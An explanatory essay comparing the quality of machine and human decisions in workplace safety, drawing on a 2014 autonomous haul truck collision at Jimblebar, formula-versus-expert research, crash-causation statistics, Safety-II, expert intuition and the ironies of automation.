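# Do machines make better workplace safety decisions than people, and how can the two be compared?

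## Why machine and human decisions are hard to compare

Machines now make some operational decisions, meaning choices during work that affect whether someone gets hurt. People used to make all such decisions and still make most of them. In surface mines, autonomous haul trucks carry rock along routes that a control system assigns and brake for obstacles that their sensors detect. At Roy Hill, an Australian iron ore mine, 78 of these trucks have moved more than 500 million tonnes of material, according to The Construction Index's *Autonomous trucks haul half a billion tonnes* (2026). Elsewhere, software stops a warehouse robot when a worker steps into its path, or ranks workplaces for a safety inspector to visit. It is hard to establish whether machines make these decisions better than people do, and a 2014 collision in Western Australia shows why.

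### The collision at Jimblebar

*Automation Experience with a Global Perspective* (Haight and Burgess-Limerick, 2023) describes a collision between an autonomous truck and a water cart at Jimblebar, an open-pit mine owned by BHP, on 16 August 2014. Autonomous trucks were hauling mine waste on the night shift when a control room operator directed one to turn right at an intersection and drive a loop that would bring it under an excavator's bucket on the pit floor. The intersection and loop existed in the control system, but no sign or marking on the ground alerted people driving ordinary vehicles. A water cart, which wets the haul roads, was coming the other way, and its driver did not know where the truck was about to go. The driver tried to get clear after recognising the truck's path, but the two vehicles collided. The driver suffered minor injuries, and the truck was significantly damaged.

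The state's safety regulator, WorkSafe WA, lists three direct causes in its *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226*. The paths of the two vehicles crossed. The mine had released the loop for use in the control system without marking the intersection or communicating its purpose. And at about 40 km/h, the truck could not respond quickly enough to prevent the crash once it detected the water cart in its assigned path. The regulator lists inadequate procedures for planning and assigning roads in the control system as a contributory cause. It also notes that the water cart's driver was not fully aware of where the truck was going, even though the cart had a display for monitoring the truck's path.

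The truck made only a small part of the decisions involved in this incident, so "machine error" would be an incomplete description. People released the loop, a person assigned the turn, the truck's control system braked or failed to brake in time, and another person tried to steer clear. People and autonomous machines ordinarily share decisions in this way. Under the international standard ISO 17757, quoted in NSW Resources' *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant Guideline*, a machine is in autonomous mode when it performs all the safety-critical functions of its defined operations without an operator, even if a person still supplies the destination.

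The decisions also differed in how much time they allowed. Braking and evading are fast control decisions that take seconds, and much depends on response time, the interval between when a hazard can be perceived and when braking, steering or another response begins. Releasing the loop was a slower judgement about a hazard. Somebody could have driven out to look at the intersection, asked a colleague, or delayed the change until the signs were up. Choosing which site to inspect or which fault to repair first is also a slower judgement. A machine may be far better than people at fast control and poor at judging hazards, or the reverse, so evidence about braking cannot settle whether people or machines should plan the roads.

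### Would a human driver have avoided it?

WorkSafe WA does not estimate what a driver in the truck's cab would have done, and the facts it gives are not enough to work it out. It does not give the distance at which the truck detected the water cart or the truck's response time in seconds. At 40 km/h a truck covers about eleven metres every second, so even a small difference in response could have mattered, or the water cart could already have been too close for anyone to respond in time.

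Comparing the two requires knowing the counterfactual, which is what would have happened in the same situation if a person had decided instead of the machine, or the machine instead of the person. No investigator can observe this directly. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference, and Holland (1986), *Statistics and Causal Inference*, is a standard reference. A textbook treatment, *Problem of causal inference*, illustrates it with an imaginary patient, Joyce, who lives four more years on the standard treatment but would have lived only one more after the new surgery. Her doctors can never learn what would have happened after the surgery. The same problem arises at the mine, because the encounter happened once, with a machine driving the truck.

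The phrase "same situation" is also ambiguous, because a human could be substituted for the machine in several ways. If a human driver took over at the instant the water cart became detectable, the outcome would depend almost entirely on reaction time and brakes. If the driver took over a little earlier, before the turn began, they might have seen the lights of an oncoming vehicle and waited. If people replaced the whole system, the mine would have had no loop that existed only in software, and the two drivers might have spoken by radio. These comparisons could easily give different answers. A manufacturer will tend to consider the first one fair, and a truck driver the third.

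The comparison also depends on which human the machine is compared with. Haight and Burgess-Limerick write that it is not known whether autonomous trucks are more likely than trucks with drivers to slide on wet roads. They think it possible, and perhaps probable, that an experienced and alert operator would notice the state of the road and respond. That seems reasonable, but it depends heavily on the operator being experienced and alert, and real drivers are sometimes neither. WorkSafe WA's *Significant Incident Report No. 240* records that in July 2015 a haul truck driver hit a grader in good conditions and did not see it until after the collision.

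A human benchmark is the level of human performance, measured or assumed, used to judge a machine. Regulators already use such benchmarks. *Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (2015), a code of practice from the state's Department of Mines and Petroleum, says an autonomous operation should be at least as safe as could reasonably be expected of a non-autonomous one, even when the system loses communications. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) reports that the United Nations and European Union rules for automated vehicles on public roads both use human driving performance as their baseline.

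The comparison also depends on which people the machine is measured against. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) allows for a comparison with unimpaired drivers only, which is a harder test for the machine than a comparison with all drivers, including drunk ones. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, write that the average behaviour of highly trained nuclear plant operators, who follow set procedures, may be fairly simple to describe. Car drivers vary too much with age, experience and country for that. Haul truck drivers probably fall in between, since they work under site rules and on known roads but still get tired and distracted.

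A benchmark must also match the machine's operating domain, meaning the places, speeds, weather and tasks its makers designed it for. The Jimblebar truck should be compared with people driving haul trucks on similar pit roads at night. A figure for all mine vehicles, or for all drivers, would mislead. The case also shows that a domain can be poorly maintained, because the intersection existed in the truck's virtual layout but not on the ground for the water cart driver. The 2015 code lists this fault among its risks as a "failure to convert virtual intersection to actual on the ground".

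### From one event to many

If nobody can determine whether a machine or a person made the better decision in a single case, the alternative is to count outcomes across many cases. That requires a record of what happened and a measure of how often it could have happened, and both are less reliable than one would like.

If the water cart had stopped just short of the truck, the event would have been a near miss, one that could have injured someone but did not. Near misses are more common than injuries and so more useful for statistics, but they are recorded only if somebody notices and reports them. Haight and Burgess-Limerick describe a near miss from January 2018 in which the driver of a light vehicle passed less than ten metres from an autonomous truck and told no supervisor. It was discovered in replays from the truck. Two human drivers might have had the same encounter and left no record.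 A mine's recorded near misses could therefore rise after it automates, even as the real number falls.

Exposure is the amount of risky activity against which harm is measured, such as miles driven, hours worked or people present. A count of incidents means little without it. The Government of British Columbia's *Weekly Summary of Reportable Incidents* (2026) for the week to 1 March lists two loaded autonomous trucks that slid, one of them into the oncoming lane, but doesn't give the hours of operation needed to calculate a rate. Dividing incidents by truck hours helps, though an hour of driverless haulage is not quite equivalent to an hour of manned haulage. The Western Australian code advises mines to separate autonomous fleets from manned operations where they can, and a truck with fewer people near it has fewer chances to hurt anyone, regardless of how good its decisions are.

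### What "better" can mean

Much of the disagreement about these machines comes from people using "better" to mean different things. The word can mean that the machine makes a better choice in one situation, as in the question about the truck and the water cart. It can mean that the machine has a lower rate of harm over many situations. Or it can mean that the whole workplace is safer with the machine in it, counting everyone who works there and every task the machine creates or removes.

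Suppose, with invented figures, that a mine's truck drivers injure ten people in a million truck hours, and that one technician is hurt servicing the fleet in the same period. The mine then switches to autonomous trucks, which do less harm than the drivers did, injuring four people over the next million truck hours. One of the four was in a water cart at an unmarked intersection where, we can suppose, any driver would have seen the cart's lights and made the better decision to wait. The new system also needs technicians to walk up to stalled trucks, restart them and maintain the radio network, and eight technicians get hurt. Total injuries therefore rise from eleven to twelve. A manufacturer who advertises the fall from ten to four and a union that objects to the rise in total injuries would both be using correct figures.

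The extra tasks in the example are realistic, even if the figures are not. Burgess-Limerick, Horberry and colleagues point out in *Mining automation human-systems integration* that automation changes people's roles and introduces new tasks. Organisations often underestimate how much these changes matter, above all the need for someone to respond when a component fails in an unexpected way.

Automation can also make a workplace safer even if the machine decides no better than a person, or somewhat worse, because a driverless truck has no driver to injure. When lightning struck an autonomous truck in January 2018 and a tyre exploded, nobody was hurt, and Haight and Burgess-Limerick suggest that the outcome could easily have been more serious with a manned truck. Removing the driver is a real benefit, but it isn't evidence about the quality of the truck's decisions. Injury figures for a whole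 mine reflect both.

A single accident rate can hide differences in how severe the harm is and who suffers it. Thieme and colleagues note that an autonomous system might have fewer everyday accidents but a greater potential for catastrophe. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* recommends counting major and minor injuries as well as deaths, and checking whether the machine shifts risk onto vulnerable road users.

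### Howard's questions

In *Artificial intelligence*, John Howard (2019) posed questions to the people who study and manage workplace safety about decision support systems, software that draws on large amounts of data to help someone choose. Howard was at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US government's research institute for the field, but the commentary gives the author's own views. Howard asked whether these systems can prevent catastrophes such as chemical plant explosions, help to place firefighters during a wildfire, or help to decide how to control a risk under uncertainty. Howard also asked whether they can recommend effective measures against complex risks that accumulate, recognise a near miss before workers see how near it was, or override a person who is about to make a choice that would kill or badly injure someone.

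Most of these concern slower judgements, but the last one extends to fast control, which is no longer hypothetical. *Tech company Hexagon launches autonomous vehicle intervention system at global scale* (Arnoldi, 2026) reports the launch of a product that, according to its maker, intervenes in surface mine vehicles to prevent collisions. Howard asks whether a system can take over, but whether it should depends partly on what the person would have done without it. If the system takes control and nobody dies, it is hard to show afterwards that the person would not have braked in the next half second.

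Howard also warns that some accident analyses protect the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator. If investigators blame a worker's inattention for an accident that a confusing display or an unmarked road caused, any comparison based on accident records will underrate people and make the machine look better than it is.

There are three competing views on how to respond to these difficulties. The first is that machines already make better decisions than people in enough safety-critical tasks that restricting their use causes deaths and injuries. The second is that people should stay in charge of safety decisions, because they understand circumstances that a machine's designers did not foresee and because someone must be accountable for the result. The third is that doing better than a human is the wrong standard, because, as Thieme and colleagues argue, accepting a machine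 that is only as safe as current practice may mean missing the chance of something considerably safer.

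## The case that machines already decide better

The case for machines starts with human weaknesses. A haul truck driver near the end of a night shift is tired, may look away at the wrong moment, and occasionally comes to work after drinking. A control system monitors the road as closely in the twelfth hour as in the first. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, found that driverless taxis run by Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its president, David Harkey, gives the same reason, saying that human drivers "can be impaired or drowsy or suffer lapses in attention".

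Supporters also argue that software applies the same rule to every obstacle, whoever is on shift. They add that when engineers find a fault in the rule, they can send the fix to every truck in the fleet, whereas after one driver's mistake, a mine has to retrain its other drivers, some of whom will forget.

A moral argument against delay follows from this. Jonathan Adkins is chief executive of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents US state highway safety offices. In its *New IIHS Research Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash Less Often Than Human* (2026), he complains that people expect autonomous vehicles to be flawless while accepting human driving that kills more than 36,000 Americans a year, and says, "Progress, not perfection, must be the standard." On this view, a regulator who holds back a better machine until it is perfect is responsible for the injuries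 it would have prevented in the meantime.

Consistency also carries a risk, because a bad rule reaches the whole fleet as fast as a good one. Ten trucks running the same software might all fail at the same intersection, which ten drivers with different habits probably would not. Howard (2022), in *Algorithms and the future of work*, traces the risks of workplace algorithms to errors in their data, flaws in their design or coding, and users who disregard their limits. Howard adds that some self-learning algorithms can change their decision logic during operation. Software therefore applies the same rule every time only if its makers keep it fixed between updates.

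Tiredness and distraction matter most in tasks that need fast control, such as braking. For slower judgements, supporters of machine decisions can cite seventy years of research by psychologists comparing formulas with experts.

### Formulas against experts

The American psychologist Paul Meehl started the debate in 1954 when he asked, in his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, whether an expert who weighs up a case informally predicts its outcome better or worse than a fixed formula that uses the same information. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells an early example from the Illinois parole system of the 1920s. The sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age and type of offence, scored each fact 1 if it was favourable and 0 if not, and added up the scores. Only one of the 68 men who scored at least 16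 reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 who scored below five.

Meehl found 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strict the selection criteria were. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the expert or better, according to the extracts in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl cautioned that nearly all the studies were about predicting success in training, reoffending or recovery from psychosis, and that little was known about how skilled the experts were. Some researchers had also tested a formula on the same people they used to build it, which makes the formula look more accurate than it is.

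One of these studies is relevant to the common proposal to let a person make the final decision. Fourteen counsellors predicted the grades of 543 new college students after interviewing each one for at least 45 minutes. Eleven counsellors were less accurate than a formula using only an aptitude test and high school rank, and the other three were not significantly better than it. Counsellors who saw the formula's prediction before making their own tended to do worse than the formula alone, though that result was only borderline significant.

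The largest summary is a meta-analysis that William Grove and colleagues published in 2000, which pooled the results of 136 earlier comparisons. Recht reports that the formula was substantially more accurate in 46% of them, the two methods were about equal in 48%, and the expert was substantially more accurate in fewer than 6%. A second meta-analysis in 2006 collected 48 predictions, of which 52% favoured the statistical method and 10% the expert.

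Supporters of machines have good evidence that formulas rarely do worse than experts. They have weaker evidence that formulas usually do better, since the two performed about equally well in about half the comparisons in the larger study. A formula that only matches the expert may still be worth using because it is cheaper, but it won't prevent additional injuries.

### How a formula can beat the expert it copies

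Surprisingly, a formula can beat an expert even when it is built only from the expert's own judgements. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes the method, which psychologists call bootstrapping. A researcher collects an expert's past judgements, finds the formula that best reproduces them, and uses it in the expert's place. The researcher never uses the real outcomes to set the formula's weights.

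In an invented example, a maintenance supervisor estimates how many days the brakes on four haul trucks will last. The supervisor considers whether each truck's brakes have light or heavy wear and whether its route is flat or steep.

| Truck | Supervisor's estimate (days) | Formula's estimate (days) | Actual life (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light wear, flat route | 46 | 40 | 42 |
| Light wear, steep route | 24 | 30 | 36 |
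| Heavy wear, flat route | 14 | 20 | 20 |
| Heavy wear, steep route | 16 | 10 | 14 |

The formula comes entirely from the supervisor's column. The supervisor's estimates average 35 days for light wear and 15 for heavy wear, a difference of 20 days. They average 30 days for flat routes and 20 for steep ones, a difference of ten. The formula that best fits the four estimates therefore gives 40 days to the truck with light wear and a flat route, and subtracts 20 for heavy wear and ten for a steep route.

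The supervisor's estimates miss the actual brake life by six days on average, and the formula's miss by three. The supervisor would also have sent the wrong truck to the workshop first, because the brakes estimated to last 14 days lasted 20. The supervisor had a sensible policy but applied it unevenly, adding six days for some trucks and subtracting six for others, perhaps because of a busy morning or a recent breakdown. Fitting the formula averages out these lapses, exactly here because the figures are invented, but only roughly with real estimates. The formula still keeps the supervisor's consistent errors, such as subtracting ten days for steep routes, which really shorten brake life by six.

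Dawes measures accuracy by the correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. If an expert's lapses are unrelated to the outcome, the expert's accuracy equals the accuracy of the underlying policy multiplied by the correlation between the expert's judgements and that policy. For example, if the policy correlates 0.5 with the outcome and the expert's judgements correlate 0.8 with the policy, the judgements correlate only 0.4 with the outcome, while the formula, which applies the policy without lapses, correlates 0.5.

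Real experts showed the same pattern. In one study that Dawes reviews, 29 clinical psychologists tried to distinguish neurosis from psychosis in 861 patients using personality test scores. Formulas built from their judgements beat 26 of them, but the average correlation rose only slightly, from 0.28 to 0.31. The gain was larger, from 0.33 to 0.50, when psychology students at Illinois predicted other students' grades.

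Dawes knew of one published exception, in which 43 bank loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average, the officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, compared with 72% for the formulas built from their judgements. After another psychologist rescaled the financial ratios, 72% of the formulas were more accurate than the officers they were based on. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly, more than either the officers or the formulas.

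The experts' sense of how much each factor matters added little or nothing to the formulas built from their judgments. Dawes and a colleague, Bernard Corrigan, tested this by generating 10,000 formulas for each of five sets of data. They chose the weights at random but kept each variable counting in the right direction, so that a better test score always raised the prediction. On average these random formulas did about as well as the ones built from experts, and in three of the five sets they did better. Formulas that gave every variable equal weight did better still. Consistency still helps, since a random formula is as consistent as any other.

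The experts' skill lay in knowing which factors to look at. Dawes cites doctors who examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. The doctors' overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the features they had recorded did. The formula still depended on the doctors to spot and record those features. Similarly, a formula for approving new roads at Jimblebar could have helped only if somebody had thought to record whether there were signs on the ground.

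Dawes concludes that if adding up a few numbers gives a more accurate prediction than intuition, then relying on intuition is "cheating the people we serve". Supporters of machines in workplace safety could argue that it cheats workers in the same way.

### Why the scoring favours the formula

Recht argues that statistical rules win almost by definition, because researchers judge each method by its average success over many cases. Suppose a group of cases has identical recorded data, and a share *q* of them end badly. If a forecaster gives every case in the group the same probability *p* of ending badly, the average squared error is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The best forecast is therefore the group's own rate, which is a statistic.

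Suppose 30% of such cases end badly. A forecaster who says 30% every time has an average squared error of 0.21. An expert who says 10% for half of the cases and 50% for the other half, with no information about which are riskier, has an average squared error of 0.25. Experts can beat the group's rate only if they know something that isn't in the data.

Meehl accepted that experts sometimes know something the formula does not. The standard example is a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will ignore the 90% figure. But Meehl argued that experts often believe they have found such an exception, so researchers should count how often they are right when they overrule the formula. It is fair to ask for the same evidence that an experienced truck operator would notice a slippery road that an autonomous truck misses, as the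 previous section suggested might happen, and equally fair to ask it of anyone who claims the operator would not notice.

Recht also says that Meehl's result holds only when there are few possible outcomes, a machine can read the data, people care about average success, and the future resembles the past. Meehl thought experts were indispensable for open-ended questions. Ranking a list of trucks for repair fits the conditions well, but deciding how to lay out a mine's roads does not. Supporters can reply that cameras and other sensors keep expanding the range of data a machine can read, and Recht agrees that the range is growing.

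### Does human error cause 94% of crashes?

Supporters of automation often say that human error causes about 94% of road crashes, which makes it sound as if removing the human would prevent nearly all of them. The figure comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, whose investigators went to the scenes of a nationally representative sample of 5,470 crashes between July 2005 and December 2007. For each crash, they normally chose a single "critical reason". NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2015) describes this as the immediate reason for the event that led to the crash, and often the last failure in the chain of events.

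The investigators assigned the critical reason to a driver in 94% of crashes, to a vehicle in 2% and to the environment in 2%, and could not determine it in the rest. Of the driver errors, 41% were recognition failures, such as inattention, and 33% were bad decisions, such as driving too fast for the conditions. NHTSA warns that the critical reason is not meant to identify the cause of the crash or assign fault.

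That warning matters because the method favours whatever happened last. If a badly designed junction leads a driver into a late mistake, investigators label the driver rather than the junction. They also did not inspect vehicles in detail, and inferred most faults from visible external signs such as worn tyres. Someone who coded the Jimblebar collision this way might well have picked the truck's late response, because it came near the end, and overlooked the unmarked loop.

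Despite its own warning, NHTSA stated in a section of its website promoting automated vehicles that "94% of serious crashes are due to human error", as Sentinel Colorado reported. Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, called the agency's use of the figure dangerous and said it relieved everybody else of responsibility. In Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022), Homendy explained that the board's investigators look at the vehicle, the road and the regulator as well as the driver. In remarks on an aviation accident, Homendy (2026) said more generally that human error in complex systems "isn't a cause; it's a consequence".

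Even if drivers did cause 94% of crashes, a machine might not prevent them, because it would introduce errors of its own. A survey of crashes also leaves out the dangers that drivers saw and avoided. Suppose drivers meet 1,000 dangerous situations and crash in ten of them, nine times through their own error. A machine that avoids those nine crashes but crashes in 2% of the 990 situations that the drivers got through safely will crash about 21 times in total.

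*Self-driving vehicles could struggle to eliminate most crashes* (IIHS, 2020) uses the same survey to estimate how many crashes driverless cars would prevent. It reports that 23% of the crashes came from failures of perception alone and 10% from a driver who was drunk, ill or asleep. Better sensors and constant attention should prevent those crashes, provided that the sensors work perfectly. The other two-thirds were unavoidable or involved mistakes in predicting what others would do, in planning or in carrying out a manoeuvre. A machine designed to take the same risks as a human driver could repeat many of those mistakes.

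Partners for Automated Vehicle Education, a group of self-driving companies and researchers, objected that this was too pessimistic. Fudzilla reported that the group read the same results as showing that 72% of the crashes were avoidable, if those involving speeding or breaking traffic laws were included. The two estimates differ mainly in their assumptions about design. A machine can keep to a speed limit perfectly if its makers program it to, but IIHS points out that passengers may want to go faster. Mines have an advantage here because their trucks carry no passengers, although production targets could also create pressure to go faster.

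### From prediction to action

Another limit of applying the research on formulas to safety is that it compared predictions, while a truck has to act. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) makes this objection about medicine. Psychologists showed that formulas assess patients' risks better than doctors do, but this does not establish that patients would be better off if doctors had to follow fixed treatment guidelines. The number of correct yes-or-no predictions is also a poor measure of how well formulas or people estimate probabilities.

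Probabilities matter because some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose that failing to brake for a real obstacle is 100 times as bad as braking for nothing. The truck should then brake whenever the chance of an obstacle exceeds 1 in 101, or about 1%. At a 5% chance, a system that picked the more likely answer would classify the road as clear and drive on. Driving on would be the wrong decision, even though the road would be clear 95% of the time. Better predictions make good decisions possible, but someone also has to judge sensibly how bad each mistake is.

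The analogy is even weaker for emergencies. The classic studies dealt with hundreds of similar cases whose outcomes researchers later learned. Dawes notes that a formula with statistically fitted weights needs 15 or 20 past cases for each variable before it beats equal weights. A formula with ten variables would therefore need 150 to 200 cases. No mine has that many collisions at unmarked intersections, and the next emergency may involve something else, such as a burst tyre or a washed-out road. Equal weights need less data, but somebody must still know in advance which variables matter.

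Supporters reasonably reply that events that are rare for one person are common for a fleet. If a hazard appears once in every million miles, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would meet it about once in 83 years, and would have no practice when it came. Waymo's cars covered about 50 million driverless miles in the period that IIHS studied, so they would have met it about 50 times, and every car could benefit from what engineers learned. Engineers can also recreate an encounter in simulation, vary the speeds and the light, and test the software on thousands of versions. Novelty doesn't automatically favour people either. Recht observes that when new cases are completely unlike old ones, an expert can't handle them any better than a formula can.

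The strength of the reply depends on the size of the fleet and how quickly its surroundings change. Roy Hill's 78 trucks, even if they never stopped, would log about 680,000 hours a year, so a hazard that arises once in a million truck hours would appear less than once a year. A manufacturer could pool records from many mines, but their roads, weather and traffic rules differ, and each mine keeps moving its roads as it digs. Recht warns that statistical rules lose accuracy as conditions change unless somebody keeps updating them. Simulation can supply some of the missing situations, but only those an engineer has recorded or thought to include. An unmarked intersection like the one at Jimblebar is easy to simulate now, but before August 2014 someone would have had to imagine it first.

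## The case for keeping people in charge of safety decisions

People who want humans to stay in charge of safety decisions argue that workplaces keep producing situations no designer planned for, and that workers deal with nearly all of them without anyone recording it. At Jimblebar, for example, nobody foresaw what could happen at an unmarked intersection, but a person driving a truck up to it might have slowed down because something looked wrong. Supporters of human control also argue that people should make these decisions because a machine can't be held accountable when one goes badly.

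### What accident records leave out

The Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel argues that organisations learn about safety from a badly skewed sample. If a task goes wrong once in 10,000 attempts, investigators study the one failure and ignore the 9,999 successes. Hollnagel calls this approach Safety-I, because it treats safety as having as few accidents as possible. In a 2014 book he set out an alternative, Safety-II, which treats safety as the ability to make things go right under changing conditions. Written procedures never match the day's conditions exactly, so workers adjust to a missing tool or a patch of wet ground, and the job usually goes well because of these adjustments. When an adjustment occasionally causes an accident, investigators record it as human error.

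If the water cart's driver at Jimblebar had got clear in time, the decision that prevented the collision might well not have appeared in the statistics. A mine that replaces its drivers because of their recorded errors also loses their ability to prevent accidents in ways that go unrecorded.

Such rescues are missing from the 94% figure for driver error too, but the objection is much weaker against a comparison of overall crash rates. If drivers often rescue themselves, their crash rate per mile is already lower as a result. However, a machine's crash rate can also be lower because human drivers avoided it. If the driver of the water cart had swerved clear, the autonomous truck would have had no crash on its record and would have looked safer than it was. Machines lose this help as they replace the people around them.

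*Humans are very reliable agents*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that drivers make about one fatal decision in ten billion. It starts from roughly one death per 100 million miles of driving in the United States and assumes that a driver makes 100 decisions a mile. The post offers this only as a rough estimate, and commenters raised two objections. Drivers can correct most wrong decisions with the next one, so very few of the 100 are matters of life and death. Engineers have also spent a century designing roads and vehicles around the mistakes people tend to make, so drivers don't deserve all the credit for the low death rate. The second objection partly supports keeping people in charge, since a machine that makes different mistakes may be less safe on the same roads. But even if people are extremely reliable, a machine can be more reliable still. The post used its estimate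 to explain why driverless cars had stalled, and that conclusion is now out of date because Waymo's cars have since driven millions of miles without a driver.

### Outside the operating domain

The argument is stronger when a machine is working outside the conditions it was designed for. *Using AI to Improve Safety* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis' advice to employers, gives the example of a crane operating in a warehouse, an unusual condition that a hazard detection system might fail to flag. The firm also warns that software used to rank tasks by risk may lower a task's score because crews have always finished it safely, even though the weather has changed or today's crew is new. It therefore advises that supervisors and safety professionals keep the final authority to stop work.

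A person can respond sensibly to a strange situation without understanding it. One commenter on the LessWrong post noted that a driver who sees something puzzling ahead will slow down. Software can follow the same rule only if it can detect that the situation is unfamiliar, and the commenters disagreed about how well neural networks could do that. Supporters of human control also cite famous successes in emergencies, such as the 2009 landing of an airliner on the Hudson River, but a few such cases can't show how people usually perform.

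Accountability is a separate reason for human control. Morgan Lewis writes that an employer cannot credibly escape responsibility for a hazard by saying the system raised no alert, and that a court may ask why nobody overruled a mistaken risk score. But an employer can be responsible for a decision that no person made. Companies already answer for brakes and pressure valves that act on their own. Accountability requires somebody to choose the machine, test it and set its limits, but it doesn't require a person to make each decision. Accountability can also go wrong if a company keeps a person involved mainly to have someone to blame, a danger similar to the one Howard described in accident analyses.

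### How experts recognise danger

This side's best account of what experienced people can do comes from the psychologist Gary Klein. In the 1980s he and his colleagues interviewed fire commanders, expecting them to compare options before acting, but in most cases the commanders had considered only one. They recognised a fire as a familiar type, so they knew what to watch, what would probably happen next and what to do. They then imagined carrying out the plan, changed it if they foresaw a problem, and looked for another only if they couldn't make it work. Klein named this recognition-primed decision making.

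In one of Klein's best-known cases, a lieutenant led a crew into a house to put out what seemed to be a small kitchen fire. The water had little effect, the living room was too hot for such a small fire, and the fire was oddly quiet. The lieutenant felt uneasy and ordered everyone out. The floor collapsed soon afterwards. The main fire was directly beneath them, in a basement the lieutenant hadn't known about.

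Daniel Kahneman had good reason to doubt such stories, having spent decades documenting the errors of intuition. McKinsey's *Strategic decisions*, an interview with him and Klein, presents the two psychologists as members of opposing schools who found a surprising amount of common ground. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) agreed that anyone judging an intuition should ask how predictable the environment is and whether the person has had a proper chance to learn its regularities. They call an environment valid if its cues have a stable relation to what happens next. *Expertise*, a set of course notes on the paper, contrasts chess and poker, which meet this condition, with the stock market, where prices should already reflect any public cue. A valid environment can still involve a lot of luck, as poker does. Learning its regularities takes long practice with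 quick, clear feedback. An expert's confidence is not a reliable guide to whether an intuition is sound.

These conditions favour some people in a mine more than others. A haul truck driver learns within seconds, many times a shift, whether the brakes have held on a wet ramp. A manager who approves a new road layout may never find out that it was dangerous, because most bad layouts don't cause a collision for months, if ever. The manager may feel just as sure as the driver but has had far less chance to learn. Parole boards and college counsellors also get slow feedback, which may help explain why formulas did so well in the studies Meehl collected.

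The agreement is also a problem for the case for people. If a workplace is regular enough to train a driver's intuition, it is probably regular enough to train software too, provided that the software can sense the same cues. A completely new situation fails the test for trusting intuition. The lieutenant's decision suggests a partial answer. Long experience of ordinary kitchen fires let the lieutenant notice that this one was different, and leaving the building was safe whatever the explanation was. Experts may be good at noticing that something is wrong even when the problem is too new for anyone to be an expert in it. This claim is more modest and more plausible than the claim that people handle new situations well. It still has to be tested by counting cases, as Meehl insisted, because people don't tell stories about the crews who left a building whose floor held.

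### An independent safety layer

In *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (EHS Today, 2026), Michael Bearman argues that AI can steer a robot and choose its route but should never decide whether the robot stops before reaching a worker. Bearman worries that a learned system may misread an unusual scene in ways that nobody can predict beforehand or fully explain afterwards. Engineers rate a safety function, such as this stop, by its performance level, a measure of how reliably it works, including when parts fail. Bearman says that a high rating requires the function to work whether or not the navigation software has interpreted its surroundings correctly.

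In place of the AI, Bearman proposes a second automatic system that monitors how close people are, how fast the robot is moving and whether the sensors are working, and responds according to fixed rules that engineers can verify. This system still stops the robot if the navigation software misinterprets a ladder or crashes. People write the rules and inspect the site for uneven floors or low obstructions beforehand. MarketScale's *Robot Safety Is a Survival Skill, Not a Perk* lists Bearman as chief administrative and safety officer of Vecna Robotics, a warehouse robot company, so he has a commercial interest in the subject.

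The proposal suits a slow robot that can stop safely almost anywhere better than a vehicle on a fast road, where stopping can cause a crash and a fixed distance rule doesn't specify whether to brake or swerve. Fixed rules also have to cover the right hazard. EHS Today describes a 2018 incident in which a robot at a New Jersey fulfilment centre punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. The robot had worked as its designers intended, but its safety system did not account for what it was carrying. A rule about keeping away from people would not have helped. Someone had to consider the contents of the boxes beforehand, a job Bearman assigns to the people who assess the site.

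### The trouble with supervising a machine

Most organisations choose a simpler remedy and ask a person to watch the machine and step in when necessary. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is harder than it sounds. The paper dealt with industrial plants and aircraft, but much of it applies unchanged to a mine's control room.

Bainbridge observed that designers automate because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. These include handling rare failures, which is often the hardest part of the job. Designers also ask the operator to monitor the system, although even a well-motivated person can't keep effective watch for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. An alarm can help, but somebody then has to notice if the alarm breaks.

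At its speed, the Jimblebar truck would have travelled another 33 metres while a controller spent three seconds working out what was happening. A controller also can't easily check the reasoning of a machine that the company bought because it takes in more information, faster, than a person can. In such cases, the controller can at most judge whether the result looks acceptable.

Bainbridge's other concern is practice. Operators keep their skills by using them, and a good automatic system gives them little reason to. When the system fails, somebody who hasn't controlled the process by hand for months has to manage an abnormal situation. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training people. Simulators and regular periods of manual control help, but simulators can't cover faults that nobody has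 thought of.

Researchers have since measured automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to stop checking it, when it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, with suggestions they believed came from AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

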